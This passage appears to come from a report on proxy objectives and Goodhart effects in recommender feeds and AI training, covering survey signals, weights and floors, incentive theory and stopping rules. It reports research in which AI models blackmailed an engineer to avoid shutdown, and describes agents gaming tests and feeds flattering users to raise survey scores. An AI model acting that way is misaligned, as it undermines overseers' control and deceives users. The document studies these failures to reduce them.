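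Planning far ahead is much harder to defend for a system that can change the people who supply its reward, as most feeds and personal assistants can. A company that still wants to reward results months away should first write down which changes in users it will accept. It should then compare long-term users with similar people who haven't used the system, looking at both what has changed and how much. Scoring results by users' initial tastes can reveal a problem, but it also discourages good changes, as do the impact penalties discussed later.

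Scoring a system only on the current step is reasonable when steps barely affect one another, as in translating separate documents or filtering spam. It is also reasonable as a temporary choice when nobody yet understands the later effects, provided someone measures them and is prepared to change the system. Choosing between versions of the system by their long-term results brings back some of the pressure that the short horizon was meant to remove, so whoever chooses needs to examine the versions' behaviour as well as their scores.

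For agents that take many connected steps and can affect their own tests, permissions or monitoring, short-sighted training with an overseer's approval (MONA) is the most promising option, if the overseer can judge the steps. Farquhar and colleagues advise making each step as large as the overseer can evaluate accurately, but safely below the size at which the agent could do unacceptable damage. In January 2025 they thought MONA was probably unnecessary for the systems of the time and recommended better monitoring first, except where even rare hidden failures would be intolerable and the monitor might miss some. Agents have become far more capable since then. A coding agent that maintains the software for an electricity grid would now be a good candidate, with an engineer approving each proposed change to a safety threshold before anyone knows whether it reduces outages.

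## Measuring soft goals and giving them weight

An engineer who approves each change to an electricity grid's software can consider readability and safety without defining either. Nobody can review a content feed's decisions one by one, because it ranks millions of posts a day. For a soft goal to affect the ranking, the company needs a number that stands for the goal and a rule for how much weight that number gets relative to clicks or revenue. Giving a poor measure a large weight can do more harm than leaving the goal out.

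Such numbers mostly come from five sources, each with its own weaknesses.

| Source | Main cost | Main bias | How people or systems can game it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Survey about one item | Interrupts users, and few answer | Wording, and who chooses to answer | Content that pleases at the moment of asking |
| Survey about overall experience | Very large samples | Moods and events unrelated to the product | Asking at good moments, or asking contented users |
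| Expert labels | Experts' time | Experts' standards differ from users' | Copying the surface features that experts reward |
| Rubric scored by a language model | Writing and checking the rubric | Minor criteria crowd out major ones | Satisfying each listed criterion and nothing else |
| Written principles | Drafting them and training a model to apply them | The values of whoever wrote them | Reciting the principles without following them |

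### Asking about one item at a time

An *item survey* asks users about a single post or video, for example whether it was worth their time. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024) summarises a one-day workshop of 18 experts, including staff from seven large platforms. Five of the seven already used item surveys.

Few users see a given survey, so platforms train a model to predict how each user would answer about each item. They then rank by the predicted answer, much as they rank by predicted clicks. The predictions are weak. One platform reported a typical correlation of about 0.2 between predicted and real answers, so the predictions account for roughly 4 per cent of the variation. A weak signal can still help across millions of rankings. In a 15-day test in 2020, Facebook added predicted "worth your time" answers to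 its ranking of political posts, and views of misinformation fell by 12 per cent.

Surveys have an advantage over clicks and over buttons such as "block" and "report" because the platform can choose at random who sees the question. Heavy users then don't dominate the results, and people who want to bury a rival's posts can't decide when to vote.

The wording of a survey question can greatly affect the answers. Several participants had found that people answer differently depending on whether a survey asks if a post angers them or if it would anger others. On five-point scales, most people choose 4 or 5, which is why YouTube once offered a scale from "not good" to "absolutely outstanding". A company can also try different wordings until the answers match a quality measure it already has. Former Facebook employees have claimed that the company chose the question "Is this post good for the world?"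 because the answers correlated with other measures of misinformation. A question chosen this way may be useful, but its agreement with the older measure is not independent evidence that the older measure is right.

*Towards End-to-End Alignment of User Satisfaction via Questionnaire in Video Recommendation* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026) describes a more recent system that trains directly on survey answers. Kuaishou asks viewers "Are you satisfied with this video?" and lets them answer "satisfied", "dissatisfied" or "uncertain". The question appears on about 0.5 per cent of video views, and fewer than 2 per cent of viewers who see it click on it, so fewer than one view in 10,000 produces an answer.

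If Kuaishou mixed its survey answers with its records of clicks and watch time, the answers would have almost no effect on the model. Li and colleagues therefore gave the survey its own small set of parameters, trained only on survey answers. The main ranking model uses what these parameters have learned, and an extra training term pushes it to rank videos that satisfied people above videos that didn't.

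Kuaishou tested the system for seven days on 5.1 per cent of its traffic, in two parts of its service. "Satisfied" answers rose by 0.9 and 0.5 per cent respectively, and "dissatisfied" answers fell by 0.7 and 1.1 per cent. Watch time also rose by about half a per cent in each part, so satisfaction and watch time didn't conflict much, at least during this one-week trial.

The trial's main weakness is that it measured satisfaction with the same question used to train the system. Li and colleagues checked the survey against behaviour and found that people who said they were satisfied with a video also watched and interacted with it more, which shows they weren't answering at random. But the survey is meant to correct behavioural signals, so its most valuable answers are the ones that contradict those signals, and this check doesn't validate them. Kuaishou also surveys only people who have watched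 for at least seven seconds or reached the halfway point, which leaves out anyone who stopped sooner. Because the question appears during the video, it also misses later regret. A second question, asked the next day and never used in training, would address both the missed regret and the reuse of the same measure.

### Choosing the question that predicts a return visit

In *Retentive Relevance*, Bakhshi, Nguyen and colleagues at Meta asked people who had just seen a recommended video how likely they were to return to the platform for more posts like it. They collected 63,708 answers in 18 countries and compared this question with two others, which they asked separate samples: whether the video was worth the person's time, and how well it matched their interests.

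The researchers then predicted who would come back the next day, first from behaviour and background alone and then with one survey answer added.

| Information used | Correct predictions, all users | Correct predictions, users with little history |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour and background only | 78.0% | 73.0% |
| Plus "likely to return for more like this" | 83.0% | 76.0% |
| Plus "worth your time" | 78.0% | 73.2% |
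| Plus "matches your interests" | 78.2% | 73.1% |

Meta built a model that predicts how any user would answer the return question about any video, and used it to adjust the ranking. In a 14-day trial, sessions per user rose by 0.03 per cent, with a margin of error of almost the same size. Reported content fell by about 1.4 per cent and "not interested" clicks by 2.6 per cent.

The fall in complaints is good evidence that the new signal removed some content people disliked. The prediction results are harder to interpret. A question about how likely people are to return should predict whether they return, but someone with a habit they would like to break could truthfully answer "very likely". Asking whether the video was worth the person's time is closer to the soft goal, but it added nothing to the forecast. One possible reason, which the workshop identified, is that nearly everyone gives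 a high rating. Another is that people often return to things that weren't worth their time. If so, a company that chooses survey questions by how well they predict retention will tend to discard those that measure something other than retention. Bakhshi and colleagues acknowledge that their results don't establish any longer-run value to users.

### Asking about the whole experience

Some soft goals can't be measured one item at a time. A person may enjoy every video in an evening and still wish they had gone to bed. Platforms therefore also ask users about a whole session, a week or their life in general.

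These surveys work best when the question is narrow. Meta has regularly asked Facebook and Instagram users whether they experienced bullying, nudity, misinformation and similar problems in the past seven days. In a 2020 Instagram experiment, recent product changes reduced how severe people said the bullying was, but not how many people reported it. Such answers can reveal harm that an automatic classifier misses, because whether a message feels like harassment depends partly on who sent it and what happened before.

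Questions about broad outcomes such as general well-being rarely detect the effect of a product change. According to Cunningham and colleagues, changes to ranking usually shift measures of well-being and political polarisation by less than 0.05 standard deviations after one to six months. Only very large experiments can detect an effect that small. Instagram found that hiding like counts reduced reports of negative social comparison by 2 per cent but had no effect on general well-being.

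A null result in such an experiment doesn't show that the product has no effect on well-being. The feed is one influence among many, and comparing two versions of it can't measure the effects they share. Broad surveys make poor training signals because the answers arrive late and vary mostly for reasons other than the feed. They are more useful as an occasional check on a large change.

People also lose patience with frequent questions. *What News Recommendation Research Did (But Mostly Didn't) Teach Us About Building* (2025) describes how POPROX, a platform for research on news recommendations, keeps its weekly survey short. The survey measures each concept with one question and rotates the concepts over five weeks. Each concept therefore comes up only about ten times a year, so a problem could last a month before the survey covered it.

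### What "meaningful social interactions" measured

In 2018, Facebook began ranking its main feed for what it called *meaningful social interactions*. This soft goal was a reasonable response to complaints that people were scrolling passively through videos and news. To put it into practice, Facebook relied heavily on predictions of whether a post would attract comments, shares and reactions.

A count of comments doesn't distinguish congratulations from insults, so writers can raise it by starting arguments. A 2021 study of Facebook and Twitter posts, one of many that Cunningham and colleagues collected, found that people shared posts about their political opponents about twice as often as posts about their own side.

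Facebook's internal tests of the change, which were later leaked, found small benefits or none. In a 2018 comparison with users who kept the old ranking, the number of people reporting the highest satisfaction rose by 0.5 per cent. A survey of 100,000 people found no difference in general well-being after six months. Another large analysis looked at whether people were satisfied with the feed, found it relevant and saw posts from people who mattered to them, the last of which is close to what the change was supposed to improve. The differences were barely significant or not significant.

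In 2021, Facebook stopped using predicted comments or shares to rank political posts higher. This is the strongest sign that the measure had not worked as intended, at least for politics. Two other platforms at the workshop said they also ranked political and health content differently from other content.

The internal tests could have missed much of the harm because they compared one group of users with another. If publishers respond to a new ranking by writing angrier posts, people in both groups see those posts, and the difference between the groups stays small. In an interview for *Ranking Content On Signals Other Than User Engagement* (Hendrix, 2024), former Meta employee Ravi Iyer recalls publishers telling the company that its incentives led them to publish things they weren't proud of. Iyer was speaking of engagement incentives in general, so his account doesn't show how much the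 2018 change contributed. Together with the null results, it suggests that the company had raised its count of interactions without making them much more meaningful.

Facebook could have used a closer measure by asking a random sample of people whether an exchange of comments had been worthwhile. It could then have given comments a large weight only where the answers were positive.

### Paying experts to judge quality

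Some platforms have used people or software to give each item a score that doesn't depend on who is looking at it. Google pays people to judge search results using about 200 pages of guidelines. LinkedIn predicts whether a post shares "knowledge and advice". Facebook has used professional raters to score posts on how much they inform, connect or entertain.

Expert labels are most useful where quality competes with engagement, a conflict many of the workshop's participants had found. An internal Facebook analysis in 2019 found that posts with higher predicted engagement were significantly more likely to score as low quality on the company's own system. In 2021 and 2022, between 60 and 80 per cent of the posts and links on Facebook's published most-viewed lists failed basic outside checks, such as whether the content was original and the account wasn't anonymous.

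Removing engagement from the ranking doesn't fix this. When Facebook showed some users the newest posts first in 2020, the share of posts from untrustworthy sources in their feeds rose by 70 per cent. The normal ranking used quality scores as well as predicted engagement, and the chronological feed used neither.

Experts are expensive, and they may value different things from the people who use the product. Publishers also learn what raters look for, so a guideline that rewards citations, for example, encourages them to add citations to poor articles. A partial defence is to consider who approves of an item as well as how many people do. A 2020 Facebook study found that comments that attracted people from across the political spectrum tended to be much higher in quality than those that attracted only one side. Twitter used a similar rule to choose which user-written corrections to display.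 Approval from people who normally disagree is harder to fake, although the rule will also hold back an accurate statement that one side dislikes.

The benefits of giving soft goals weight may arrive slowly. In Facebook's experiment with fewer quality terms, the harm from removing them took up to two years to appear. Iyer told Hendrix that it is hard to persuade colleagues to accept worse figures now for a gain that far away.

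### Rubrics scored by a language model

Language models have made a different kind of expert scoring practical. Someone writes a *rubric*, a list of criteria with instructions for scoring them, and a model applies it to as many items as needed.

In *Social Media Feed Elicitation*, Popowski, Wu and colleagues (2026) used this method to build feeds for individual Bluesky users. People tend to describe the feed they want in a sentence or two, for example by asking for "unbiased news". So a language model interviewed each participant about the purpose of the feed, the topics it should cover and the qualities of a good post. It asked one question at a time and offered examples. It then turned the answers into a rubric that described which posts deserved a score of 0.8 to 1, which deserved 0.5 to 0.7, and so on down to posts the feed should never show.

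In the main study, 400 people each described a feed in their own words. Half then had the interview, and the other half wrote a second description using a list of things to consider. Everyone compared the feeds from their first and second descriptions.

| Second method | Preferred the second feed | No preference | Preferred the first feed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interview | 48% | 23% | 29% |
| Written description with a checklist | 33% | 37% | 28% |

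People who had the interview liked 56 per cent of the posts in the resulting feed, up from 50 per cent in their first feed, and disliked 22 per cent, down from 28. The checklist made no significant difference, so most people seem to need specific questions before they notice what they have left out. One participant asked for sports news and got a first feed that was mostly about soccer. The participant explained only in the interview that this meant American football, basketball, baseball and mixed martial arts.

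An earlier version of the study shows why a more complete list of goals isn't always better. The interview feed's ordering matched participants' own choices between posts 61 per cent of the time, compared with 48 per cent for the original feed, which is no better than chance. Yet participants were almost evenly split on which feed they preferred overall, 40 per cent to 38. One participant had asked for positive posts, but the interview added so many details about fashion that positivity carried little weight, and the participant preferred the original feed.

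The rubric identified real preferences but not how much each one mattered. Popowski and colleagues then added a step in which people marked every answer as mildly preferred, preferred or essential, and they used this version in the main study. Other things changed too, so the step may not explain all of the improvement. Some people in the main study still found their interview feeds repetitive, and nobody used a feed for more than one session.

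A rubric can also reward the right answer for the wrong reasons. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic tested models in fictional scenarios where an AI has a strong goal and an unethical way to achieve it, such as blackmailing an engineer who plans to shut it down. Claude Sonnet 4 behaved badly in 22 per cent of these tests. The researchers generated thousands of similar scenarios, used a language model to remove every response in which the AI took the unethical option, and trained on the roughly 10,000 that remained. Bad behaviour fell only to 15 per cent. Selecting responses with the preference model from Anthropic's ordinary training worked even worse.

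They then produced new responses with added instructions to think carefully about ethics, and removed the instructions before training. These responses had to pass the same check, but more of them explained why the unethical option was wrong. Training on them reduced bad behaviour to about 3 per cent. The check measured whether the AI resisted temptation, which both sets of responses did equally well. It did not measure these explanations, which made the new set much better for training.

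### Teaching principles instead of scoring behaviour

A developer can also try to teach a model reasons directly. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) sets out in detail how Anthropic wants its models to think and behave, and the company uses it in training. A principle can apply to situations that no survey or rubric anticipated, but it reflects the views of the people who wrote it, and a model may learn to recite it without acting on it.

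Kutasov and colleagues tested several ways to train on such principles. In the most efficient method, a user, rather than the model, faces an ethical dilemma and asks for advice. The model gives a thoughtful answer that another pass of the model has rewritten to fit the constitution. Training on about three million *tokens*, or word fragments, of these conversations reduced bad behaviour in the test scenarios to around 1 per cent. Training on scenarios like those in the test took about 28 times as much data to match that result. Without the rewriting step, the rate of bad behaviour was 19 per cent.

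The researchers also trained models on documents about the constitution and on stories about AIs that behave well. In one experiment, this reduced the rate of blackmail from 65 to 19 per cent, although the stories weren't about blackmail. The benefit lasted through later reinforcement learning on tasks meant to make the model harmless.

The comparison between training methods shows how a proxy can improve without its goal. Training on scenarios that resembled the test lowered the test score for bad behaviour, but it didn't improve the model's results on a broader automated audit. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic had trained on such scenarios, almost never resorted to blackmail in the test, but it misbehaved in unfamiliar situations far more often than later models trained with the newer methods. Training on the advice conversations improved results on both the test and the audit, probably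 because the conversations looked so different from the test that the model couldn't succeed by recognising the test.

OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reports less encouraging results. Researchers trained one model on documents about well-behaved AIs and another on documents about badly behaved ones, and the two scored about the same on realistic tests of conversation and agent behaviour. The documents about badly behaved AIs did affect behaviour in situations close to those they described, but this effect tended to disappear after further training in reasoning. OpenAI used different documents and a different model, and it calls these results early, but they are still a reason to doubt that just any well-meaning text will work.

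Kutasov and colleagues don't believe that teaching a model principles would stop it from learning to exploit its rewards if the training tasks encourage it to. If a coding agent reads a statement about honest work and then earns reward for thousands of tricks that pass the tests, it has strong evidence that passing the tests counts more than honesty. Teaching principles can supplement a good objective, but a bad objective still has to be fixed.

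### Weights and floors in the content feed

Once a soft goal has a usable measure, the designer has to decide how that measure will affect the system's choices. The simplest method is to add it to the objective with a weight. The alternative is a guardrail, which leaves the objective unchanged but sets a minimum value for the measure.

Both are easy to try in the content feed, where true utility is revenue plus engagement quality plus diversity plus well-being ($A+B+C+D$) and the squares of the four can't add up to more than 100. Maximising $A+B$ alone gave 14.1 out of a possible 20. Suppose the designers now measure $C$ and $D$ perfectly and give each a weight of $w$. The system maximises

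$$A + B + w(C + D)$$

At the maximum, the level of each attribute is proportional to its weight, so true utility is

$$U(w) = \frac{20(1+w)}{\sqrt{2+2w^2}}$$

| Rule | Diversity $C$ | Well-being $D$ | True utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original proxy | 0 | 0 | 14.1 |
| Weight of 0.25 on $C$ and $D$ | 1.7 | 1.7 | 17.1 |
| Weight of 0.5 on $C$ and $D$ | 3.2 | 3.2 | 19.0 |
| Weight of 1 on $C$ and $D$ | 5 | 5 | 20 |
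| Weight of 2 on $C$ and $D$ | 6.3 | 6.3 | 19.0 |
| Weight of 1 on $C$ only | 5.8 | 0 | 17.3 |
| Floor of 2 under $C$ and $D$ | 2 | 2 | 17.6 |
| Floor of 4 under $C$ and $D$ | 4 | 4 | 19.7 |
| Floor of 7 under $C$ and $D$ | 7 | 7 | 16 |

Leaving well-being and diversity out of the objective loses 29 per cent of the possible utility, while including them at half or twice the correct weight loses about 5 per cent. Even a weight of 0.25, where the correct weight is 1, recovers half of the loss. So designers who can't agree on how much well-being is worth should still include it. However, the calculation assumes a perfect measure, and adding diversity alone does not protect well-being.

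A floor of 4 does almost as well as the correct weight, and the designer doesn't have to decide how much revenue a unit of well-being is worth. The designer does still have to choose the level of the floor. A floor of 7 leaves so little room for revenue and engagement that the feed does worse than with a floor of 2, and a floor of 8 is impossible to satisfy. The system also has no reason to go above the floor, so it will settle exactly on it. If the measure reads slightly too high, the real attribute will end up slightly too low, so a sensible designer sets the floor with some margin.

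The two methods respond differently when conditions change. Suppose a new advertising format lets the feed earn four times as much revenue from the same resources. With a weight of 0.5, diversity and well-being fall from 3.2 to 1.2, even though the weight is unchanged, because each now costs more in lost revenue. With a floor of 4, they stay at 4. By the simple sum, the weighted feed is still slightly better, at 43 against 42, because the extra revenue makes up for the loss. Anyone who thinks that no amount of revenue makes up for a ruined community has reason to doubt the sum and keep the floor.

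Popowski and colleagues found that when a single prompt judged both whether a post was on topic and how good it was, posts on subjects the user had ruled out could still score highly because of their other qualities. They split the task in two, with a first pass that removed excluded posts and a second that ranked the rest, and this worked better than treating exclusions as one criterion among many.

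Meta adjusts video rankings using predicted answers to its return survey. A video gets a boost only if the predicted chance of a positive answer is above 76 per cent, and a penalty only if it is below 38 per cent. Videos in between keep their old rank. Because predicted survey answers are noisy, this limits the influence of predictions that are little better than guesses.

Setting a minimum for an average can also leave some people far below that minimum. Cunningham and colleagues cite a change to YouTube's recommendations that aimed to show less "unhealthy" content to the 5 per cent of users who saw the most of it. A few diet videos may be harmless to most people but dangerous to someone with an eating disorder, and only a limit for the most exposed users takes that into account.

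Real weights are much harder to set than those in the example. A platform's ranking formula may contain hundreds of terms. Running a long experiment for every combination of weights is impossible, and hidden differences between users distort estimates from ordinary usage records. The workshop's participants had no agreed method even for finding the weights that maximise retention, which is easy to count. For a soft goal, the designer can ask people about specific trades, such as how much relevance they would give up in their feed for fewer angry posts, and start with a weight in the range of their answers.

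### When flattery raises the score

Suppose the designers measure diversity with a survey, and the system discovers that it can also raise the answers by flattering users. For example, it could tell them how broad-minded their feed is. Flattery $F$ has no value, and it uses screen space and attention in the same way as the other attributes. If each unit of flattery adds $a$ points to the survey, the system maximises

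$$A + B + (C + aF)$$

The squares of all five quantities now share the limit of 100. Well-being is still missing from the objective, so it stays at zero.

| Survey points per unit of flattery | Without the survey | Survey at full weight | Floor of 4 on the survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 14.1 | 17.3 | 17.0 |
| 1 | 14.1 | 15.0 | 15.6 |
| 2 | 14.1 | 11.3 | 14.7 |

If flattery raises the survey score as easily as real diversity does, the survey is still worth adding, but it loses most of its benefit: true utility is 15 instead of 17.3. If flattery works twice as well, adding the survey at full weight makes the feed considerably worse than ignoring diversity. Adding the survey stops helping when flattery yields about 1.2 survey points per unit.

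The floor does better in both cases because it limits how much the system gains by raising the survey score. Once the score reaches 4, more flattery has no further benefit to the system. A small weight has a similar effect. When flattery is twice as effective as diversity, a weight of 0.2 on the survey gives a true utility of 14.8, slightly higher than when the survey is left out. A measure that is easy to game should therefore get less weight than the importance of its goal suggests.

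A designer can't determine the value of $a$ from the survey alone, since both kinds of improvement raise the score. The designer should look for a rise in the score that other evidence doesn't support. If people say their feed is more diverse but the range of sources they see hasn't grown, the designer should lower the weight or replace the question.

### Adjusting predictions after training

*Misaligned by Design* (Autor, Caplin and colleagues, 2025) found that training a system with the same weights that people will use to judge it can backfire. The paper examines software that looks for pneumonia in chest X-rays. Missing a case can be fatal, while a false alarm is usually an inconvenience. Suppose a missed case is 99 times as bad as a false alarm. Engineers often build such a ratio into the *loss function*, the formula for the errors that training is meant to reduce.

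The researchers compared two ways to use the ratio. In the first, they trained the model with errors on pneumonia cases counting 99 times as much. In the second, they trained it with ordinary, unweighted errors and applied the ratio to its predictions afterwards. If the model's honest estimate of the chance of pneumonia is $q$, the adjusted prediction in a simple yes-or-no case is

$$p = \frac{99q}{99q + (1-q)}$$

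They judged both methods by the weighted loss, which only the first had used in training. The second method did better in all five runs, and its average loss was 7 per cent lower. A score for the resulting diagnoses was also about 6 per cent better. The second method also reduced average loss by between 1.4 and 27 per cent for three other chest conditions and for two image-recognition tasks with a different type of model. The quality of the final decisions improved less, and for two of the chest conditions it didn't change.

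Autor and colleagues explain this by separating the incentive to learn to tell cases apart from the incentive to choose the right prediction. The weights give the right incentive for choosing, but they make the best prediction high for almost everyone, so there is less to gain from learning. A patient with a 10 per cent chance of pneumonia gets an adjusted prediction of 92 per cent, and one with a 50 per cent chance gets 99 per cent. Those patients differ greatly, but training with the weights gives little reward for telling them apart. Training without the weights gives a much stronger incentive to learn the difference, and the predictions can then be adjusted to account for the harm of a missed case.

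The theory doesn't imply that weighted training is always worse, since the weights can strengthen the incentive to learn when probabilities are very close to 0 or 1. The experiments covered only classification, and all the comparisons used an extreme ratio of 99 to 1 except one, which weighted each chest condition by how rare it was. The adjustment also depends on the model's original probabilities being accurate. The trade-off was between two kinds of error about one fact, which is simpler than a trade-off between revenue and well-being. The result may not carry over to a language model that learns from a reward for whole answers.

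It does support a common way to build a feed. A company can train one model to predict clicks and another to predict survey answers, each as accurately as possible, and weight and combine the predictions only when ranking posts. The weights then don't distort what either model learns. The company can also change them quickly, without retraining the models, when a measure turns out to reward arguments instead of conversation.

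## Limiting optimisation when something important stays unmeasured

Some goals can't be measured well enough to include in an objective, even with a small weight. Employers have long had this problem, and one solution economists found is to pay less for work that is easy to measure.

### When the best bonus is zero

Standardised tests can measure basic skills but reveal little about pupils' curiosity or clear thinking. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, use this example to show that paying teachers by test results can make them work harder but also draw their time away from whatever the tests leave out.

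Suppose a teacher has two tasks and the school can measure only task 1. The bonus that is best for the school and the teacher together is

$$\alpha_1 = \frac{B_1 - B_2\,C_{12}/C_{22}}{1 + r\sigma_1^2\left(C_{11} - C_{12}^2/C_{22}\right)}$$

Here $\alpha_1$ is the bonus for each unit of measured performance, and $B_1$ and $B_2$ are what the school gains from a little more effort on each task. $C_{11}$ and $C_{22}$ describe how quickly each task becomes more tiring as the teacher does more of it. $C_{12}$ describes how much working on one task makes the other more tiring, so it is positive when the tasks compete. $r$ is the teacher's dislike of risk, and $\sigma_1^2$ is the amount of noise in the test.

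In a numerical example, a school gains 10 from extra effort on tested skills and 20 from extra effort on untested ones. The example sets $C_{11} = C_{22} = 1$, and $r\sigma_1^2 = 1$ for the noisy test.

| How the tasks interact ($C_{12}$) | Best bonus, noisy test | Best bonus, perfect test |
|---|---|---|
| They help each other (−0.25) | 7.7 | 15 |
| They are independent (0) | 5 | 10 |
| They compete a little (0.25) | 2.6 | 5 |
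| They compete strongly (0.5) | 0 | 0 |

In the bottom row, pay shouldn't depend on test scores even if the test is perfect. If the tasks competed still more, the formula would give a negative bonus. But teachers can lower test scores without any effort, so the school would do best to pay no bonus.

Holmstrom and Milgrom's second example is a builder who renovates a house. If the job is worthless without care and attention, which the owner can't measure, the best contract has no bonus for finishing on time, even if the builder doesn't mind risk. Holmstrom's *Pay For Performance and Beyond* (2018) gives Wells Fargo as an example of a company that pushed a measure too hard. The bank set its branch managers demanding sales targets, and some of them opened accounts that customers hadn't asked for. The accounts earned about $2.6 million, but the bank paid $185 million in penalties and badly damaged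 its reputation.

Weak bonuses are one of several remedies in this theory. An employer can also put the easily measured tasks in one job with strong incentives and the rest in another with a fixed wage. Employers can also restrict what people may do, which is why firms tend to limit outside work most strictly when performance is hard to measure. A software company could similarly let an agent optimise the speed of an isolated component while people remain responsible for the design. This works only if making the component faster doesn't make the rest of the program harder to maintain.

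Holmstrom and Milgrom assume that people will do some work without a bonus, so a teacher on a fixed salary still teaches clear thinking. That assumption doesn't hold for a system that only maximises a score. Halving its reward doesn't change what it does, because the same action still earns the most. Weakening the incentive therefore means limiting the search or balancing the score against something else. A language model trained on human writing is more like the salaried teacher, since it already does some useful things that nobody rewards. Several of the methods below try to preserve that behaviour.

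### Freezing attributes and updating the proxy

In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model, a system that keeps optimising one incomplete proxy eventually drives every omitted attribute to its minimum. They also prove that two changes to the model can prevent this.

One approach is to hold the omitted attributes at their starting values. If the proxy then values the remaining attributes exactly as the true objective does, every gain in the proxy is an equal gain in true utility, by Proposition 2. The content feed started with revenue and engagement quality at 2 each and diversity and well-being at 6.5 each, for a true utility of 17. With diversity and well-being fixed, the system can raise the other two to about 2.8 each, which brings true utility to 18.6, compared with 14.1 under unrestricted optimisation. But the system can't reach the best possible feed, which has a true utility of 20, because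 that requires giving up some diversity and well-being.

The other change is to let people update the proxy. Updates alone aren't enough, because a system could ruin an omitted attribute for a tiny gain before anyone reacts. By Proposition 3, the only safe response to such a system is to switch it off at once. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell therefore assume that the system is *efficient*, meaning that it reduces an omitted attribute only as far as needed to improve the ones in its proxy.

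With an efficient system, the designer should build the proxy from the attributes with the highest sensitivity, meaning those where a small amount of resources adds the most true utility. By Theorem 3, if every included attribute has strictly higher sensitivity than every omitted one, raising the proxy also raises true utility within some region around the current state. Proposition 4 extends this to a series of updates, provided that the system moves slowly enough to stay inside each region until the next update. The guarantee lasts until an omitted attribute becomes as sensitive as the least sensitive included one.

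That can happen well short of the best state. Suppose the feed is at (3, 3, 3, 8.5), with far too much well-being and too little of everything else. Three attributes tie for the highest sensitivity, so a proxy with two attributes can't include all three. Proposition 5 combines both remedies by including the most and the least sensitive attributes in each proxy while the system holds the others fixed.

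| Round | Attributes in the proxy | State afterwards | True utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | – | (3, 3, 3, 8.5) | 17.5 |
| 1 | Revenue and well-being | (6.4, 3, 3, 6.4) | 18.8 |
| 2 | Revenue and engagement quality | (5, 5, 3, 6.4) | 19.4 |
| 3 | Diversity and well-being | (5, 5, 5, 5) | 20 |

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that this procedure converges to the best state if true utility has no increasing returns, costs have no economies of scale, and the compactness condition from their earlier theorem holds.

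Neth objects that the procedure requires the same measurements that designers lacked when they resorted to a proxy. Any attribute may have to enter the proxy at some point, so the designer must be able to measure them all. Estimating sensitivity requires knowing how true utility responds to each attribute. Holding omitted attributes fixed is also difficult if nobody can observe them, and Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell expect this to remain hard to do robustly.

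These objections are decisive when nobody can measure an attribute, but weaker when measuring it is merely expensive. A company that can't survey well-being every day may be able to do so twice a year, and it only needs to rank the attributes' sensitivities to choose which ones to include. Such a company should change the objective when its priorities change and limit how far the system can move between reviews.

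### Stopping before the harm

Neth suggests a less demanding rule, "chill optimization", which is to build the best available proxy, optimise it, stop if things start to get worse, and then look for a better proxy and begin again. The rule requires only a sense of whether true utility is rising or falling, and a system that lets people switch it off. But it guarantees less, because things may get worse from the start.

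Delayed harm is a bigger problem. Suppose the feed's proxy rises by one point a month along the gradual path described earlier, where true utility peaks at 20 when the proxy reaches 10. If the team learns about changes in true utility a month late, it stops at a proxy of about 11, with true utility still at 19.9. If it learns four months late, the proxy has reached 14 and true utility has fallen to 16, below its starting level. Neth adds that true utility may also fall for unrelated reasons, so a team can't always tell whether the system caused the drop. Keeping some users on an older version helps identify the cause, but it doesn't make the evidence arrive sooner.

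Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, offer a stopping rule that doesn't depend on observing harm. Let $\eta_i$ record how often the policy takes each action in each state after training step $i$. Training stops when

$$\frac{J_{\text{proxy}}(\pi_{i+1}) - J_{\text{proxy}}(\pi_i)}{\lVert \eta_{i+1} - \eta_i \rVert} < g_{\max}\sin\theta$$

The left-hand side is the gain in expected proxy reward per unit of change in behaviour. On the right, $g_{\max}$ is the fastest gain any change could produce, and $\theta$ is an upper limit on the angle between the proxy and the true reward, where zero means they rank all policies identically. Early in training, small changes produce large gains, and nearly any true reward close to the proxy will rise too. Later gains require larger changes, and once the gain per unit of change drops below the right-hand side,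 some true reward within the angle $\theta$ would start to fall.

The same geometry applies to the content feed, where the angle between the proxy and the true objective is 45 degrees. If the system always makes the change that raises the proxy fastest, the result depends on the angle the designer assumes:

| Assumed angle | Proxy when training stops | True utility |
|---|---|---|
| 60° | 7.1 | 19.3 |
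| 45° (correct) | 10 | 20 |
| 20° | 13.3 | 18.1 |
| 0° | 14.1 | 14.1 |

The rule finds the best state here only because the feed's true objective would be the first to fall among those within 45 degrees of the proxy. Usually the true objective would start to fall later, so the rule stops too soon. In Karwowski and colleagues' simulations, true reward rose and then fell in 19.3 per cent of experiments. Early stopping prevented every such fall, but it lost between 10 and 44 per cent of the reward on average, depending on the environment. Losing that much reward to prevent a fall is not worthwhile for a film recommender, though it may be for a system that controls safety thresholds on an electricity grid.

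The protection also depends on $\theta$. Karwowski and colleagues suggest estimating it from expert judgements of the true reward, and warn that too low an estimate can be as bad as having no rule. A designer who doesn't know that well-being is missing from the proxy will probably underestimate $\theta$.

### Staying close to trusted behaviour

Developers of language models more often use a penalty for moving away from a *reference policy*, usually the model as it was before reinforcement learning. Training then maximises

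$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[\hat r] - \lambda\,D_{\text{KL}}(\pi\,\Vert\,\pi_0), \qquad D_{\text{KL}}(\pi\,\Vert\,\pi_0) = \sum_y \pi(y)\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)}$$

where $\hat r$ is the proxy reward, $\pi_0$ is the reference policy and $\lambda$ is the weight of the penalty. The divergence is large when the new model often gives answers that the old one rarely gave. This protects unmeasured qualities that the old model already had, such as ordinary politeness. It also preserves the old model's faults and discourages good answers that it would hardly ever have produced.

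In 2022, *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* showed what happens as a model moves away from its reference policy. The researchers used a "gold-standard" reward model in place of human judges and trained proxy reward models on its labels. The gold score rose at first and then fell, both with reinforcement learning and with *best-of-n* sampling, which generates several answers and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. For reinforcement learning, the curve was

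$$R(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta\log d), \qquad d = \sqrt{D_{\text{KL}}}$$

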